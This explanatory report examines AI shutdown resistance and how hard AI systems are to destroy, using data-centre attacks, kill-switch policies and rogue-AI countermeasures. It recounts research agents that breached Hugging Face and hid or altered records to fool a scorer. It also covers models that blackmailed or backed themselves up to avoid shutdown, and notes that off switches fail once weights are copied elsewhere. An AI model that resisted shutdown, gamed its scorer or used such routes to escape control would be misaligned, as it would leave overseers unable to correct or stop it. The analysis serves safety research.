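OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, attributes at least the vast majority of this activity to two models, an unreleased OpenAI research model (about 95%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (about 5%). METR concluded that the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly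 to find out how the scorer worked.

The agents sometimes hid their actions and tried to alter the records of them, which resembled self-protection. But in the cases METR's investigators saw, the agents' stated reason was always to fool the automated scorer, never to keep people from finding out and stopping them.

Agents also put themselves at risk for the group. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their chance of passing, and several crashed or ended their own runs while supplying the others with useful information. Other agents looked for volunteers with little of their budget left. An agent with a strong preference for continuing to run should have refused to volunteer.

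This doesn't rule out a survival motive of another kind. Many of the volunteers had almost nothing left to lose, and an agent that identified with the group could give up its own run and still resist the loss of the whole group. Hao and Ho trained models to identify with their weights or with the running process, and their results show how much such differences can matter. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, and the investigators had to rely on AI agents to read most of the transcripts. Evidence of a survival motive would have to be behaviour that the scorer can't explain, such as agents that kept resisting after they knew their scores were final.

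The breach still matters for how easy an AI is to stop, because the project did not depend on keeping any one agent running. The agent that started the main message board passed its research to a later agent with the same exercise, which then directed hundreds of others, so stopping the first agent would not have ended the project.

### Four explanations and how to separate them

The right remedy for a model that resists shutdown depends on why it resists. If the model is confused, a clearer instruction may be enough, but a model with a settled preference to keep running could understand the instruction perfectly and still ignore it.

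| Explanation | What it predicts | Experiment that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuit of the task | Resistance grows with the amount of work left and ends when the work is done or a reliable replacement takes over | Keep the instructions the same and vary how much work remains |
| Confusion about instructions | Resistance ends once the model understands that shutdown comes first | Ask the model which instruction has priority, and see whether it resists after answering correctly |
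| Imitation of human text | Resistance depends on how much the situation resembles a story about a threatened machine | Present the same facts as a drama and as a dull maintenance notice |
| Learned preference for continuing | Resistance remains after a finished task, with clear instructions and plain wording | Remove the other reasons and make the model give something up to stay on |

The best explanation of Palisade's results is that the models resisted shutdown to finish their task, but the experiments have not fully separated this from confusion about which instruction took priority. Telling a model that shutdown comes first should reduce resistance under either explanation, because it clears up any confusion and also gives a model that already understood its instructions a goal that outranks the maths. Delaying the shutdown until the task is over doesn't separate the explanations either,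 because by then there is no task left to protect and no conflict between instructions.

Varying the amount of work left would help distinguish confusion about the instructions from pursuit of the task. Suppose the shutdown comes after three problems, when some models expect one more problem and others expect 100. If the models resist only because they are confused about which instruction has priority, both groups should resist about equally often. If they resist because they are pursuing the task, the group with 100 problems left should resist more, just as the coffee robot had a stronger motive when it had more deliveries to make.

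Grok 4's results are some evidence that confusion doesn't explain its resistance to shutdown. It resisted 67% of the time after a message told it to accept shutdown even if that interfered with its task, and that instruction seems clear. But nobody can be sure how the model interpreted the message without asking it.

Imitation fits the blackmail scenario well, because affairs, deadlines and compromising emails are common in thrillers. It also fits the survival simulation in which GPT-4o attacked much less often when the prompt called the situation a game. The drop from 65% to 19% after Anthropic's training may also be evidence of imitation, but that training combined stories with principles, so either could have caused it. A cleaner test would be to train one copy of a model on stories about AIs that accept shutdown and another on stories about equally well-behaved AIs that never face it.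 If the model mainly copies what characters in its situation do, the first copy should accept shutdown more often.

Palisade also found that models resisted shutdown more when told they would never run again. This result is consistent with a fear of death, but also with the other explanations. A permanent shutdown would leave more of an agent's work unfinished than a temporary one, and the warning resembles film dialogue addressed to a machine about to be destroyed, which could prompt a model to imitate that machine.

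The evidence for a learned preference is weaker. Blackmail without a conflict of goals and Gemini 3.1 Pro's hidden backup both suggest one, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini always accepted shutdown once they had finished their work, and Gemini 3 Pro rarely protected itself when it was alone. A strong, general preference for continuing seems unlikely in these models, though the tests could have missed a mild one. Training could still produce a stronger preference in later models if they come to value continuing for its own sake because it was useful for other goals.

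Researchers could test whether a model prefers to keep running by giving it points that it can spend on something it has been trained to value. After finishing its task, the model could give up some of those points to keep running with nothing left to do. A model that did this once might be playing a role or misreading the offer, but if it did so in many unrelated situations, even when the offer was worded plainly, it would probably have a preference for continuing.

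More than one of these explanations could be true, so the best design would test every combination of a finished or unfinished task, clear or unclear instructions, and plain or dramatic wording, which gives eight versions. Resistance in the version with a finished task, clear instructions and plain wording would be hard to explain except as a learned preference. Researchers would need to run that version at least 1,000 times to have a good chance of detecting a rate as low as 0.3%. They should also repeat it while suppressing the model's awareness of being tested, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail only when that awareness was suppressed.

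## How easily an AI that does nothing to protect itself can be destroyed

Tests of current models have found little evidence of a strong, general preference for continuing to run. Suppose a superintelligence also had no such preference, and none of its other goals gave it a reason to protect itself. It wouldn't hide, copy itself or try to talk anyone out of switching it off. The claim is that such a system would be easy to destroy. Two recent disasters at data centres, a military attack and an accidental fire, give some idea of what happens to software that does nothing to save itself.

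### The drone strikes on Amazon's data centres

Early on 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. Soon afterwards, another drone struck near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. Iran was retaliating for a military campaign by the United States and Israel. According to The Stack, a technology news site, this was apparently the first physical attack on the data centres of a hyperscaler, one of the few companies with the largest cloud computing operations.

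The drones damaged the buildings and disrupted their power supply, and water from the fire-fighting ruined more equipment. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* reports that cooling systems also broke down. A data centre stops working when it loses power or cooling, even if most of its computers are intact, so the drones didn't need to level the buildings. Chan (2026) adds in *Iran’s revenge* that these huge buildings are hard to hide, and that their guards, fences and cameras are meant to stop intruders, not missiles.

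AWS kept lengthening its estimates of the repair time. On 2 March it expected recovery in Bahrain to take "at least a day", according to the status messages collected in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). By the spring it expected repairs in the UAE to take several months. In April, damage to a second part of the Bahrain operation took the whole operation offline. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) reports that AWS announced in September that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one part of its UAE operation. In late October, more than seven months after the first strikes, AWS had still not restored its services in Bahrain and parts of the UAE, according to the latest account, EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). AWS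 plans to give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

The services that ran in those buildings recovered much faster than the buildings did. Within days, the ride-hailing company Careem and the food delivery company Talabat were running again as services moved to AWS sites in Europe, the United States and Asia, though one bank's app was still down. EnterpriseAM had to move its website and restore the missing data by hand from its office systems. The strikes caused little disruption outside the Gulf, and Chan contrasts them with earlier AWS software faults that caused outages around the world.

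Most AWS customers in Bahrain moved out before the April damage, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026). MongoDB, a database company that rents machines from AWS, told its customers in *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) that it could not move their remaining Bahrain workloads elsewhere or restore them from the backups there.

*Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that the US military runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on AWS. The military hasn't disclosed whether the strikes affected its operations. Even if they did, losing those machines could not have destroyed the model, because Anthropic keeps the weights.

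### A fire and a missing backup

On 26 September 2025, a fire broke out at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon while workers were moving lithium-ion batteries. It burned for nearly 22 hours, destroyed 96 systems and forced hundreds more offline. The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025) reports that only 28 of the centre's 647 systems had a standby server, and that none of the 96 destroyed systems did.

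But 95 of those 96 systems had backups, according to Tom's Hardware's *South Korean government learns the importance of backups the hard way*. The government could therefore rebuild them on other machines, although it took 95 days to restore all 709 systems the fire affected, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days*.

The exception was G-Drive, where civil servants stored their working documents. The fire destroyed 858 terabytes of files, and there was no other copy. According to The Asia Business Daily's *We Will Accelerate Recovery*, 125,000 people actually used G-Drive. An official believed that the final versions of government reports survived, because staff also had to file those in a separate system for approvals.

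These cases suggest that the damage to a building matters less than what its owner has somewhere else:

| What survives elsewhere | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data, and machines ready to use | Careem and Talabat after the drone strikes | Running again within days |
| Data, but no standby machines | 95 of the 96 systems destroyed in Daejeon | Restored within 95 days |
| Neither | G-Drive, and data held only in AWS's Bahrain data centres | The data is gone for good |

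The owner of an AI model should find it easy to avoid the bottom row. The Korean government had no outside backup of G-Drive because the storage was too large and too slow to copy. Model weights are far smaller. The 858 terabytes lost in Daejeon could have held more than 3,500 copies of a 240-gigabyte model, and a model a hundred times larger would have taken up less than 3% of the space. Weights also change only when someone trains the model further, so a backup stays current until then.

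An agent's memory changes all the time, so a backup is out of date almost as soon as it is made, and an owner may not think hourly backups are worthwhile. A fire could therefore destroy much of an agent's memory and leave the model it ran on untouched.

A surviving copy of the weights still needs machines to run on. The smaller model would need at least three chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each to hold its weights, and the larger one at least 300. A leading developer has far more chips than that, so it could probably restart a single instance fairly soon after losing one data centre. Finding enough machines to serve millions of people again would take much longer.

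The claim is stronger if only one site can run the system, and the Gulf strikes suggest that replacing such a site could take much longer than the first estimate. Owners also recognize the risk of relying on one site. EnterpriseAM reports that the UAE, which is planning a five-gigawatt AI campus, is now considering spreading the machines across the country instead.

### The odds of erasing every copy

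Suppose people want to erase a model completely and have a 95% chance of finding and erasing any given copy. If success or failure with one copy makes no difference to the others, the chance of erasing all *n* copies is 0.95 multiplied by itself *n* times, or 0.95ⁿ. This falls quickly as the number of copies grows:

| Number of copies | Chance of erasing all, at 95% per copy | Chance of erasing all, at 99% per copy |
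|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% |
| 1,000 | Practically zero | 0.004% |

If people try to delete 100 copies of a model and succeed with each one 95% of the time, five copies survive on average, and a single copy is enough to start the model again. For even a 50% chance of deleting all 100, they would need to succeed with each copy about 99.3% of the time. The extra copies protect the model even if it does nothing to protect itself.

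The calculation is badly wrong, however, when one owner controls every copy. Suppose a developer holds all 100 and orders its staff to delete them. Nine times in ten, the staff delete every copy. One time in ten, something goes wrong and each copy has an even chance of surviving. The chance of erasing any particular copy is still 95%, because 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, but the chance of erasing all of them is now about 90% instead of 0.6%.

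How hard an AI is to destroy depends less on the number of copies than on the number of people who would have to agree to delete them. A company can erase a hundred of its own backups almost as easily as one, provided it wants to and knows where they all are. Ten copies held by ten strangers may be harder to erase, especially if the strangers live in different countries.

A developer's list of copies can also be incomplete. If there is a 10% chance that someone has stolen a copy without the developer knowing, an order to delete every copy has at most a 90% chance of erasing the model, however well the staff carry it out. The developer also couldn't tell afterwards whether the order had succeeded, because it would have no way to detect a stolen file sitting on a disk.

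Backups that share a cause of failure can be lost together, and the shared cause can also help an owner delete them. AWS divides each of its regions into at least three "availability zones", which are physically separate groups of data centres within 100 kilometres of each other. If two zones each had a one in 1,000 chance of a disabling accident in a given year, and the accidents were unrelated, the chance of both having one in the same year would be one in a million. Treating the risks as unrelated is sensible when planning for fires and power cuts, but not for a war, which could disable both zones.

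TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* reports that the March strikes disabled two of the three UAE zones at once, so the usual recovery plans, which relied on one zone covering for another, failed. AWS later said that the damage exceeded what its services "are designed to withstand". Its customers recovered by using data and machines in other regions, too far away for the same attack to reach. An owner who wanted a model to survive would do the same, and would probably also keep a copy offline, where a software fault or a mistaken order could not delete it.

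### Other people's reasons to protect it

A passive AI can have many defenders, starting with its owner, who will pay for backups, guards and locks to protect an expensive investment. Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of its deployed models, which protects those models whether or not they care about surviving.

Customers also have a stake in keeping a system running. The Daejeon fire disrupted postal deliveries and mobile identity cards, and people had trouble booking cremations. If an AI ran services like these, a government that switched it off would cause its own citizens the same trouble, so it would want good evidence of danger first.

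Suppose switching off a widely used AI would cost a country $10 billion, and officials think leaving it on has a 0.1% chance of leading to a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected loss from leaving it on is $1 billion, so officials who compared only these two sums would not switch it off until they thought the chance of disaster was above 1%. If the AI became ten times as useful, they would wait until the chance was above 10%. A superintelligence would presumably be very useful, so people might hesitate longest to switch off the system that was most dangerous to leave running.

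Users may defend a model because they like it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they thought of GPT-4o as a friend or companion. Within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers, but it withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite further protests.

GPT-4o didn't need a self-protective drive to get those extra six months. Its developers had trained it partly on people's preferences, which produced a model that many people didn't want to lose. This protection was limited, though, since OpenAI prevailed in the end. The dispute was also about a product, and users would probably have had less influence if the company had presented evidence that the model was dangerous. Even so, a delay of a few days could matter a great deal in an emergency.

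States have their own reasons to protect data centres. The British government designated them critical national infrastructure in 2024. Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, who heads cyber security for the UAE government, used the same phrase in Gulf News' *Tech leaders call for united approach to power, security, architecture for AI* and said protection must also cover the substations, cable routes and undersea links that keep a site running. Anyone who attacked such a site without the state's permission would face its police and perhaps its armed forces.

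A state's protection can also make a data centre a more attractive target for that state's enemies. In October 2026, the speaker of Iran's parliament warned governments and companies in the region not to give money, land or energy to AI firms he accused of aiding attacks on Iran. Even so, EnterpriseAM reports that work has generally continued on more than $100 billion of major AI construction projects in the Gulf, although insurance has become much more expensive.

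How easy a passive AI is to destroy therefore depends heavily on who wants to destroy it. Its owner can get past the guards and have the backups deleted, and faces mainly objections from customers and users. A government can compel the owner, but it may have to win in court first and then trust the owner to hand over every copy. An outsider has to overcome all of these defences, and among outsiders a rival state has the best chance.

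### Sabotage by a rival state

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states could stop a rival's AI project fairly easily. They expect a state to see a rival's attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence as a threat to its own survival, and to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The sabotage could range from covert interference to open attacks on data centres.

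Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If every great power knows that the others would sabotage a bid for dominance, none should attempt one. They think the leading AI powers are already in this position. They want governments to make it more stable, for instance by stating clearly what would provoke sabotage and by building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

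The events in the Gulf support part of this. Iran is not a leading AI power, yet its drones put large data centres out of service for at least seven months. A project to train a superintelligence would probably also be harder to move than Talabat was, because a delivery app can run on ordinary rented servers, while a training run needs an enormous number of specialised chips with fast connections between them.

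But delaying an AI project falls far short of destroying the AI. If a project saves its partly trained weights at another site once a day, an attack that wrecked its main data centre would set it back by at most a day of training, plus the time needed to find or build another cluster of chips. Getting another cluster could take a few weeks for a company with spare machines elsewhere, or more than a year for one without. The saboteur would have to keep finding and disabling new sites for as long as it wanted to hold the project back.

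Critics have doubted that states would know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a rival could miss a decisive advance, or could attack because of a false alarm. Better algorithms might bring a project close to superintelligence without any new data centres for a rival to see. The forecaster Peter Wildeford's *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) also questions whether states could agree on a clear line that a project must not cross, and whether sabotage would be reliable enough to enforce it.

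These doubts compound. If a state had a 70% chance of noticing a dangerous project in time and then a 70% chance of stopping it, it would succeed only about half the time. That might still be enough for deterrence, since few governments would want to spend tens of billions of dollars on a project with an even chance of being destroyed. But a government that expected superintelligence to decide the contest between the great powers might accept those odds. The odds would also be much less reassuring to people counting on sabotage to stop a dangerous AI.

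The risk of retaliation is another reason to doubt that sabotage would be easy. Iran struck the data centres when it was already at war and under bombardment. A state that attacked a nuclear-armed rival's data centre in peacetime would risk starting a war, so it might wait until it was sure the AI project was dangerous, and by then the project might have finished. Covert sabotage carries less risk of war, but it is less likely to do lasting damage, and a victim who can't tell who was responsible has no reason to be deterred by the attacker.

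A rival government would also be strongly tempted to steal the weights instead of destroying them. Theft would give it the model at a tiny fraction of the development cost, and neither the developer nor the developer's government could order anyone to delete the stolen copy. Spying on a project to decide whether to sabotage it could therefore make the AI harder to erase.

Sabotage is most likely to succeed before training ends, while the project still depends on a large site and its partly trained weights exist in only a few places. That is also when outsiders and often the developers know least about what the finished system will be able to do.

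## Whether an AI copied across the world could be destroyed

Sabotage works best while a system depends on one large site. A capable AI might instead run in many countries, copy itself to new machines and resist removal, though such a system is still hypothetical. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, examined three drastic options the United States could use against such an AI and doubted that any would work reliably.

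He assumes that the AI has spread around the world or soon will, and that officials have established that it threatens a catastrophe. He also supposes that it can act on physical as well as digital systems and keep running without people to maintain it, which is a large assumption. He considers only measures that could reach the whole world and that the United States could take alone at short notice.

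These limits exclude most of what people would try first, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, isolating parts of a network, or threatening and bargaining with the AI. Vermeer also leaves out military strikes on power and computing sites, because he thinks they would be hard to carry out worldwide. His pessimism is therefore about last resorts. It doesn't show that many governments would fail if they worked together, each dealing with the machines on its own territory. He thinks such coordination might work better, provided governments arrange it before a crisis.

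### Nuclear pulses

A nuclear weapon that explodes in space produces an electromagnetic pulse, which can damage electronics on the ground over a wide area. But the pulse is strong over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Iceland. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 detonations to cover the contiguous United States with a strong pulse, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land.

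Even a strong pulse might not destroy the computers. Walls weaken it, and many devices have some protection against electrical surges. Large computing facilities may be among the better-shielded buildings, and a weights file on an unplugged disk would probably have a good chance of surviving. Vermeer sees no practical way to find out how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off.

Electricity networks are more vulnerable, so the pulses might stop the AI by cutting off its power. They would also cut off power to hospitals, water systems and the people trying to fight the AI. An AI with shielded machines or good backups might recover before they did. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the detonations for the start of a nuclear war and respond with their own weapons.

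A government that knew where the AI was running wouldn't need any of this, because it could cut the power to those buildings. The pulses would be most useful if nobody knew where the AI was, but then they would have to cover whole continents.

### An internet shutdown

Shutting down the internet is meant to stop an AI from making more copies of itself and to stop its copies from working together. This would be difficult because the internet has so many alternative routes. It has more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned, as well as satellites and the private networks of large companies. Vermeer thinks nobody could physically disconnect all of this in time.

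Interfering with the systems that direct internet traffic might be quicker, but the United States would need control over many organisations, including foreign ones. Some of those systems exist mainly for human convenience, so a capable AI might not need them.

If the shutdown worked, it would contain the AI but not erase it, because the existing copies would remain. But by stopping the AI from making new copies, it could make it possible to erase them all. Suppose there are 1,000 copies, their number doubles every week, and people delete half of them every week. There would still be 1,000 at the end of each week. If a shutdown stopped the copying and people kept deleting half of the remaining copies each week, about one would be left after ten weeks.

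A ten-week internet shutdown would disrupt banks, emergency services, traffic control and much of industry. It would also hinder the people searching for the copies, who would probably delete fewer each week than before. A shorter shutdown might still be worthwhile if it stopped an attack in progress, but the AI could start spreading again as soon as people reconnected.

### A specialised machine against a general one

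Vermeer considers fighting the AI with other AI relatively more promising, though highly speculative. He describes "digital vermin" that would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, and a "hunter/killer AI" that would look for the rogue AI's copies and delete them.

LeCun expected a specialised machine of this kind to win every time if it had similar computing resources. Vermeer gives a reason to think the hunter would have more. The rogue AI might have to use whatever computing power it could find on machines it had broken into, while people could give the hunter entire data centres. If ability depends mostly on computing power, that difference could decide any direct contest.

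LeCun's argument is about which machine would win when the two meet, but much of the difficulty is in finding the opponent. A chess program has one king to trap and can see the whole board. The hunter would have to find every copy of the rogue AI on machines it can't see, because the rogue AI would survive if even one remained. Some copies might be on disks in drawers, where no hunter could reach them over a network.

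It would also be hard to keep the hunter specialised. The rogue AI could change its code and methods, so the hunter would have to invent new methods too. It would also need to break into computers and stay in them. A system with these abilities would have much in common with the AI it was built to destroy. Vermeer doubts that a hunter could be both free enough to succeed and restricted enough to remain under human control.

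The vermin present a similar problem. An off switch would let people get rid of them afterwards, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first. Vermeer suggests that in a bad enough crisis, people might build the vermin without a switch and deal with them later.

A hunter sent around the world by one country would also lack the police-like authority LeCun imagined for his defenders. Other governments might see it as a cyberattack and remove it, or defend their computers against it and unintentionally protect the rogue AI.

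Anthropic has tested whether an automated monitor could catch sabotage by its models, using 40 specially designed simulated attacks. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, the monitor missed half of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight of the 40 every time. Monitoring for sabotage is different from hunting for copies of an AI, and these attacks may have been harder to spot than most. But the monitor fell far short of catching every attack, even though it was looking in the right place.

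LeCun's claim is therefore plausible for a contest over particular machines, but not for erasing every copy of the AI. A good hunter might still remove it from most of the computers it was using, which could end the immediate danger even if a few copies survived.

Vermeer suggests combining the options by releasing hunters first, then shutting down the internet to stop the AI from spreading again, and using nuclear pulses only if everything else failed. The order matters because a hunter that travels over the internet can't reach new machines once the internet is down, so any copies it had missed would have to be found in some other way. Vermeer accepts that even the combination might not be enough.

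### How far hardware limits the spread

The best reason to be less pessimistic is that a large model can't run on just any computer. It runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the memory of the chips that do the calculations. A widely used AI chip from 2022 has 80 gigabytes of memory, while some that went on sale in 2025 have 288. The table shows how many chips one instance would need for its weights alone. R1 has 671 billion weights, and the largest model in the table is hypothetical.

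| Model | Size of the weights | Chips with 80 GB | Chips with 288 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 billion weights, two bytes each | 240 GB | 3 | 1 |
| R1, one byte per weight | 671 GB | 9 | 3 |
| 12 trillion weights, two bytes each | 24,000 GB | 300 | 84 |
| 12 trillion weights, half a byte each | 6,000 GB | 75 | 21 |

Very few homes or offices have even one of these chips. An AI that needed 84 of them, closely connected, would have to run mainly in data centres, which have owners, staff and electricity bills. People could check those buildings and cut their power one at a time. Vermeer leaves out local measures like this, which would work much better against a very large model than against one that could run on an ordinary computer.

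The AI could try to divide itself among many ordinary computers, but it would then run very slowly. A language model produces its answer one word or part of a word at a time, and each piece must pass through every part of the model in turn. If the model were spread over 100 home computers and each handover took 50 milliseconds, each word would take at least five seconds, and a 1,000-word answer would take well over an hour. The AI could work on many answers at once, but it would struggle to react quickly to people trying to remove it.

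Scarce hardware would limit how many instances of the AI could run, but it might not stop all of them. Suppose, for illustration, that the world has ten million suitable chips and the AI gains secret use of one in 1,000. If those 10,000 chips were conveniently grouped, they could run 33 instances of a model that needs 300 chips, or 476 of one that needs 21. Real chips would be scattered, so fewer instances could run, but even one instance of a superintelligence could be dangerous.

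The fall from 300 chips to 21 also shows how quickly this protection could weaken. Part of the fall comes from newer chips and part from storing each weight less precisely, which usually makes a model somewhat less accurate. An AI might also train a smaller model to continue its work. It wouldn't have to break into a data centre if it could get money and rent chips under a false name, since the rental company would take it for an ordinary customer.

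Hardware also limits only where an AI can run, not where its weights can be stored. Anyone who kept the weights on disk could wait until enough chips were available to run it again. A campaign against data centres might take the AI offline for months or years without erasing it. For people facing an immediate disaster, that could be nearly as good as erasing it, as long as they could monitor the chips throughout.

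In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, suggested building AI chips that work only with a valid operating licence. If every advanced chip had this feature, nobody would have to find all the copies of a rogue AI. The authorities could stop renewing the licences of suspicious users, which would leave the copies with nothing to run on.

Axios reports that versions of the technology already exist but, according to the think tank, would need strengthening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. The countries with access to these chips would also have to agree to put the mechanism in every chip. Chips sold before then would presumably keep working without a licence, so the protection would grow only as people replaced those older chips.

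### The "Robot Insurgency" exercise

Vermeer's paper begins after officials have identified the AI and agreed that it is dangerous. An exercise he and three RAND colleagues ran in 2025 suggests reaching this point could be difficult. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise's four two-hour sessions, each with 11 to 14 people. The participants included policy analysts and current and former officials, some very senior. They played the advisers who recommend a response to the president in a national security crisis.

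In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the advisers learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried it out. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They don't communicate with anyone, and their motives are unknown.

The participants' advice depended heavily on who they thought was responsible. If they blamed China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's help immediately to lock down networks and stop it from spreading. They didn't think they could do both. A rogue AI could therefore gain time if governments blamed each other, whether or not it had planned this.

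All four groups wanted to shut down the infected machines, but they thought the government had a poor ability to do so. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable or which to unplug first. They would also have needed help from the many companies, some of them abroad, that make and operate the machines. Many participants thought an effective response might be "nearly impossible" once the agents had spread as far as they had in the scenario.

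They identified some measures that would be useful no matter who was responsible, such as protecting military communications and essential services and isolating data centres that might be compromised. They also wanted secure backup systems for essential services and a detailed plan written before any crisis. Some suggested building physical off switches into robots and other machines, since an AI that controlled the software might block an order to stop.

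The exercise doesn't show whether an AI could spread this far, because the organisers wrote that into the story. The participants also had only two hours to respond. But the exercise is reasonable evidence of how prepared the American government was in 2025, since several participants had held the jobs they were playing. Poor preparation, such as not having worked out whom to contact, can make an AI hard to destroy, as can the AI's own cleverness.

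### Emergency off switches in late 2026

Governments and companies have done more about this since the exercise, mostly for models still on their developers' machines. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. The order led in practice to a worldwide shutdown because Anthropic had no way to check the nationality of so many users (*America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules*, Small Wars Journal, 2026). The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein objected that the government had enormous power over such models but no coherent rules for when to use it.

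The order shows that a government can take a closed model offline everywhere by instructing one company. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* points out that this works only on "something that lives in one place". In the same week, the Chinese company Moonshot released a coding model that anyone could use, and a few days later Z.ai, also Chinese, released a model with open weights. No order to Anthropic could affect either model, though neither release proves that open models had caught up with Anthropic's.

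OpenAI has built a faster switch for its own use. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) describes Control Room, a system that OpenAI announced in November and has installed across its research computers. Before a model produces any output, the software running it checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. If someone has stopped the job, the model stops producing output within 35 seconds. Output also stops if Control Room fails, so an agent couldn't keep itself running by disabling the switch.

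People may take much longer than 35 seconds to decide to use it. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI introduced a procedure in which an AI monitor alerts staff to dangerous behaviour. Staff must then pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, according to Axios. OpenAI wants shutdowns in severe cases to become fully automatic.

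Control Room's off switch works only if the software running the AI checks for permission. If an AI copied its weights to another company's computers and ran them with different software, that software wouldn't check, so the switch would have no effect. This kind of off switch can stop an AI only before it escapes.

The same is true of the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that members of Congress Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or stop a dangerous model. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order itself, usually starting with milder steps such as limiting access or computing power. The department could issue an order if, for example, a model sabotages an instruction to shut down, gains unauthorised access to its own weights, or causes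 at least ten deaths.

The company would also have to preserve the model's weights, presumably so that investigators could study them. Even the strongest order under the bill would therefore shut the model down without destroying it.

The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day. But the bill covers only systems offered to outside users and excludes incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face breach, which came only a few days before the bill, began in an internal test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released, so the bill might not have applied to it. The bill was still in committee in late November.

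Other governments disagree about whether such a power is worth having. The British government rejected an amendment that would have created one. According to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, it argued that Britain can't simply turn AI off and that blocking models at home wouldn't stop people from building or misusing them elsewhere. Those are good reasons not to rely on a national switch, but a country might still need one to stop a dangerous system on its own territory.

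California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has proposed giving the state emergency powers to shut down advanced models. Shutdown orders would stay in force while companies appealed. According to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, independent experts would regularly test whether models could resist shutdown or copy parts of themselves to other servers. The report behind the proposal acknowledges that it is difficult to disable a model already running on servers outside the developer's control. The tests are therefore probably more valuable than the shutdown powers, because they could reveal that a model can escape before it does so, when its developer can still switch it off.

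## What defending an AI physically would require

A system that wants to survive still needs working machines. A coffee robot that decided to resist its owner would still stop when its battery ran down. An AI under attack would need warning and somebody who could stop the attacker, as well as the power, cooling, chips and repairs that keep a data centre running. People now provide almost all of these. An AI that wanted to defend itself would have to keep those people on its side, replace them with machines, or spread itself so widely that losing their help at one site didn't matter.

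### Six needs and the people who meet them

| Need | Who meets it today | What replacing those people would take |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Grid operators, power station crews, fuel suppliers | A separate supply, and machines that could run and mend it |
| Cooling | Building engineers and water companies | Machines that could repair pumps, pipes and fans |
| Working chips | A few chip makers and their many suppliers | Factories, mines and transport that ran without people |
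| Repairs | Technicians with a store of spare parts | Robots with good hands, and the same spare parts |
| Warning of attack | Guards with cameras on the ground, armed forces for the air | Sensors that reach far beyond the site |
| Stopping an attacker | Guards, police and armed forces | Weapons, and machines or people willing to use them |

Software could already take over some of this work, such as watching camera feeds, diagnosing faults and restarting chips. A superintelligence would presumably do all three better than tired night-shift workers. But a person or robot would still have to carry a new pump into a cooling plant and bolt it down.

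The needs also differ in urgency. A data centre that loses power stops at once unless it has batteries or generators, and generators run only while their fuel lasts. But if every chip factory closed, a system already running might carry on for years.

A large AI site is also hard to supply with power. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on a family of models it trained, reports that tens of thousands of chips can start or pause at the same moment. The site's demand then jumps or drops by tens of megawatts, which strains the grid, and someone has to keep supply and demand in balance. The research organisation Epoch AI assumes that cooling and other overheads take another 14% on top of what the computers use, or 140 megawatts for a site with a gigawatt of computers. To run independently of the grid, an AI would therefore need its own large power station, along with crews, fuel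 and parts for it.

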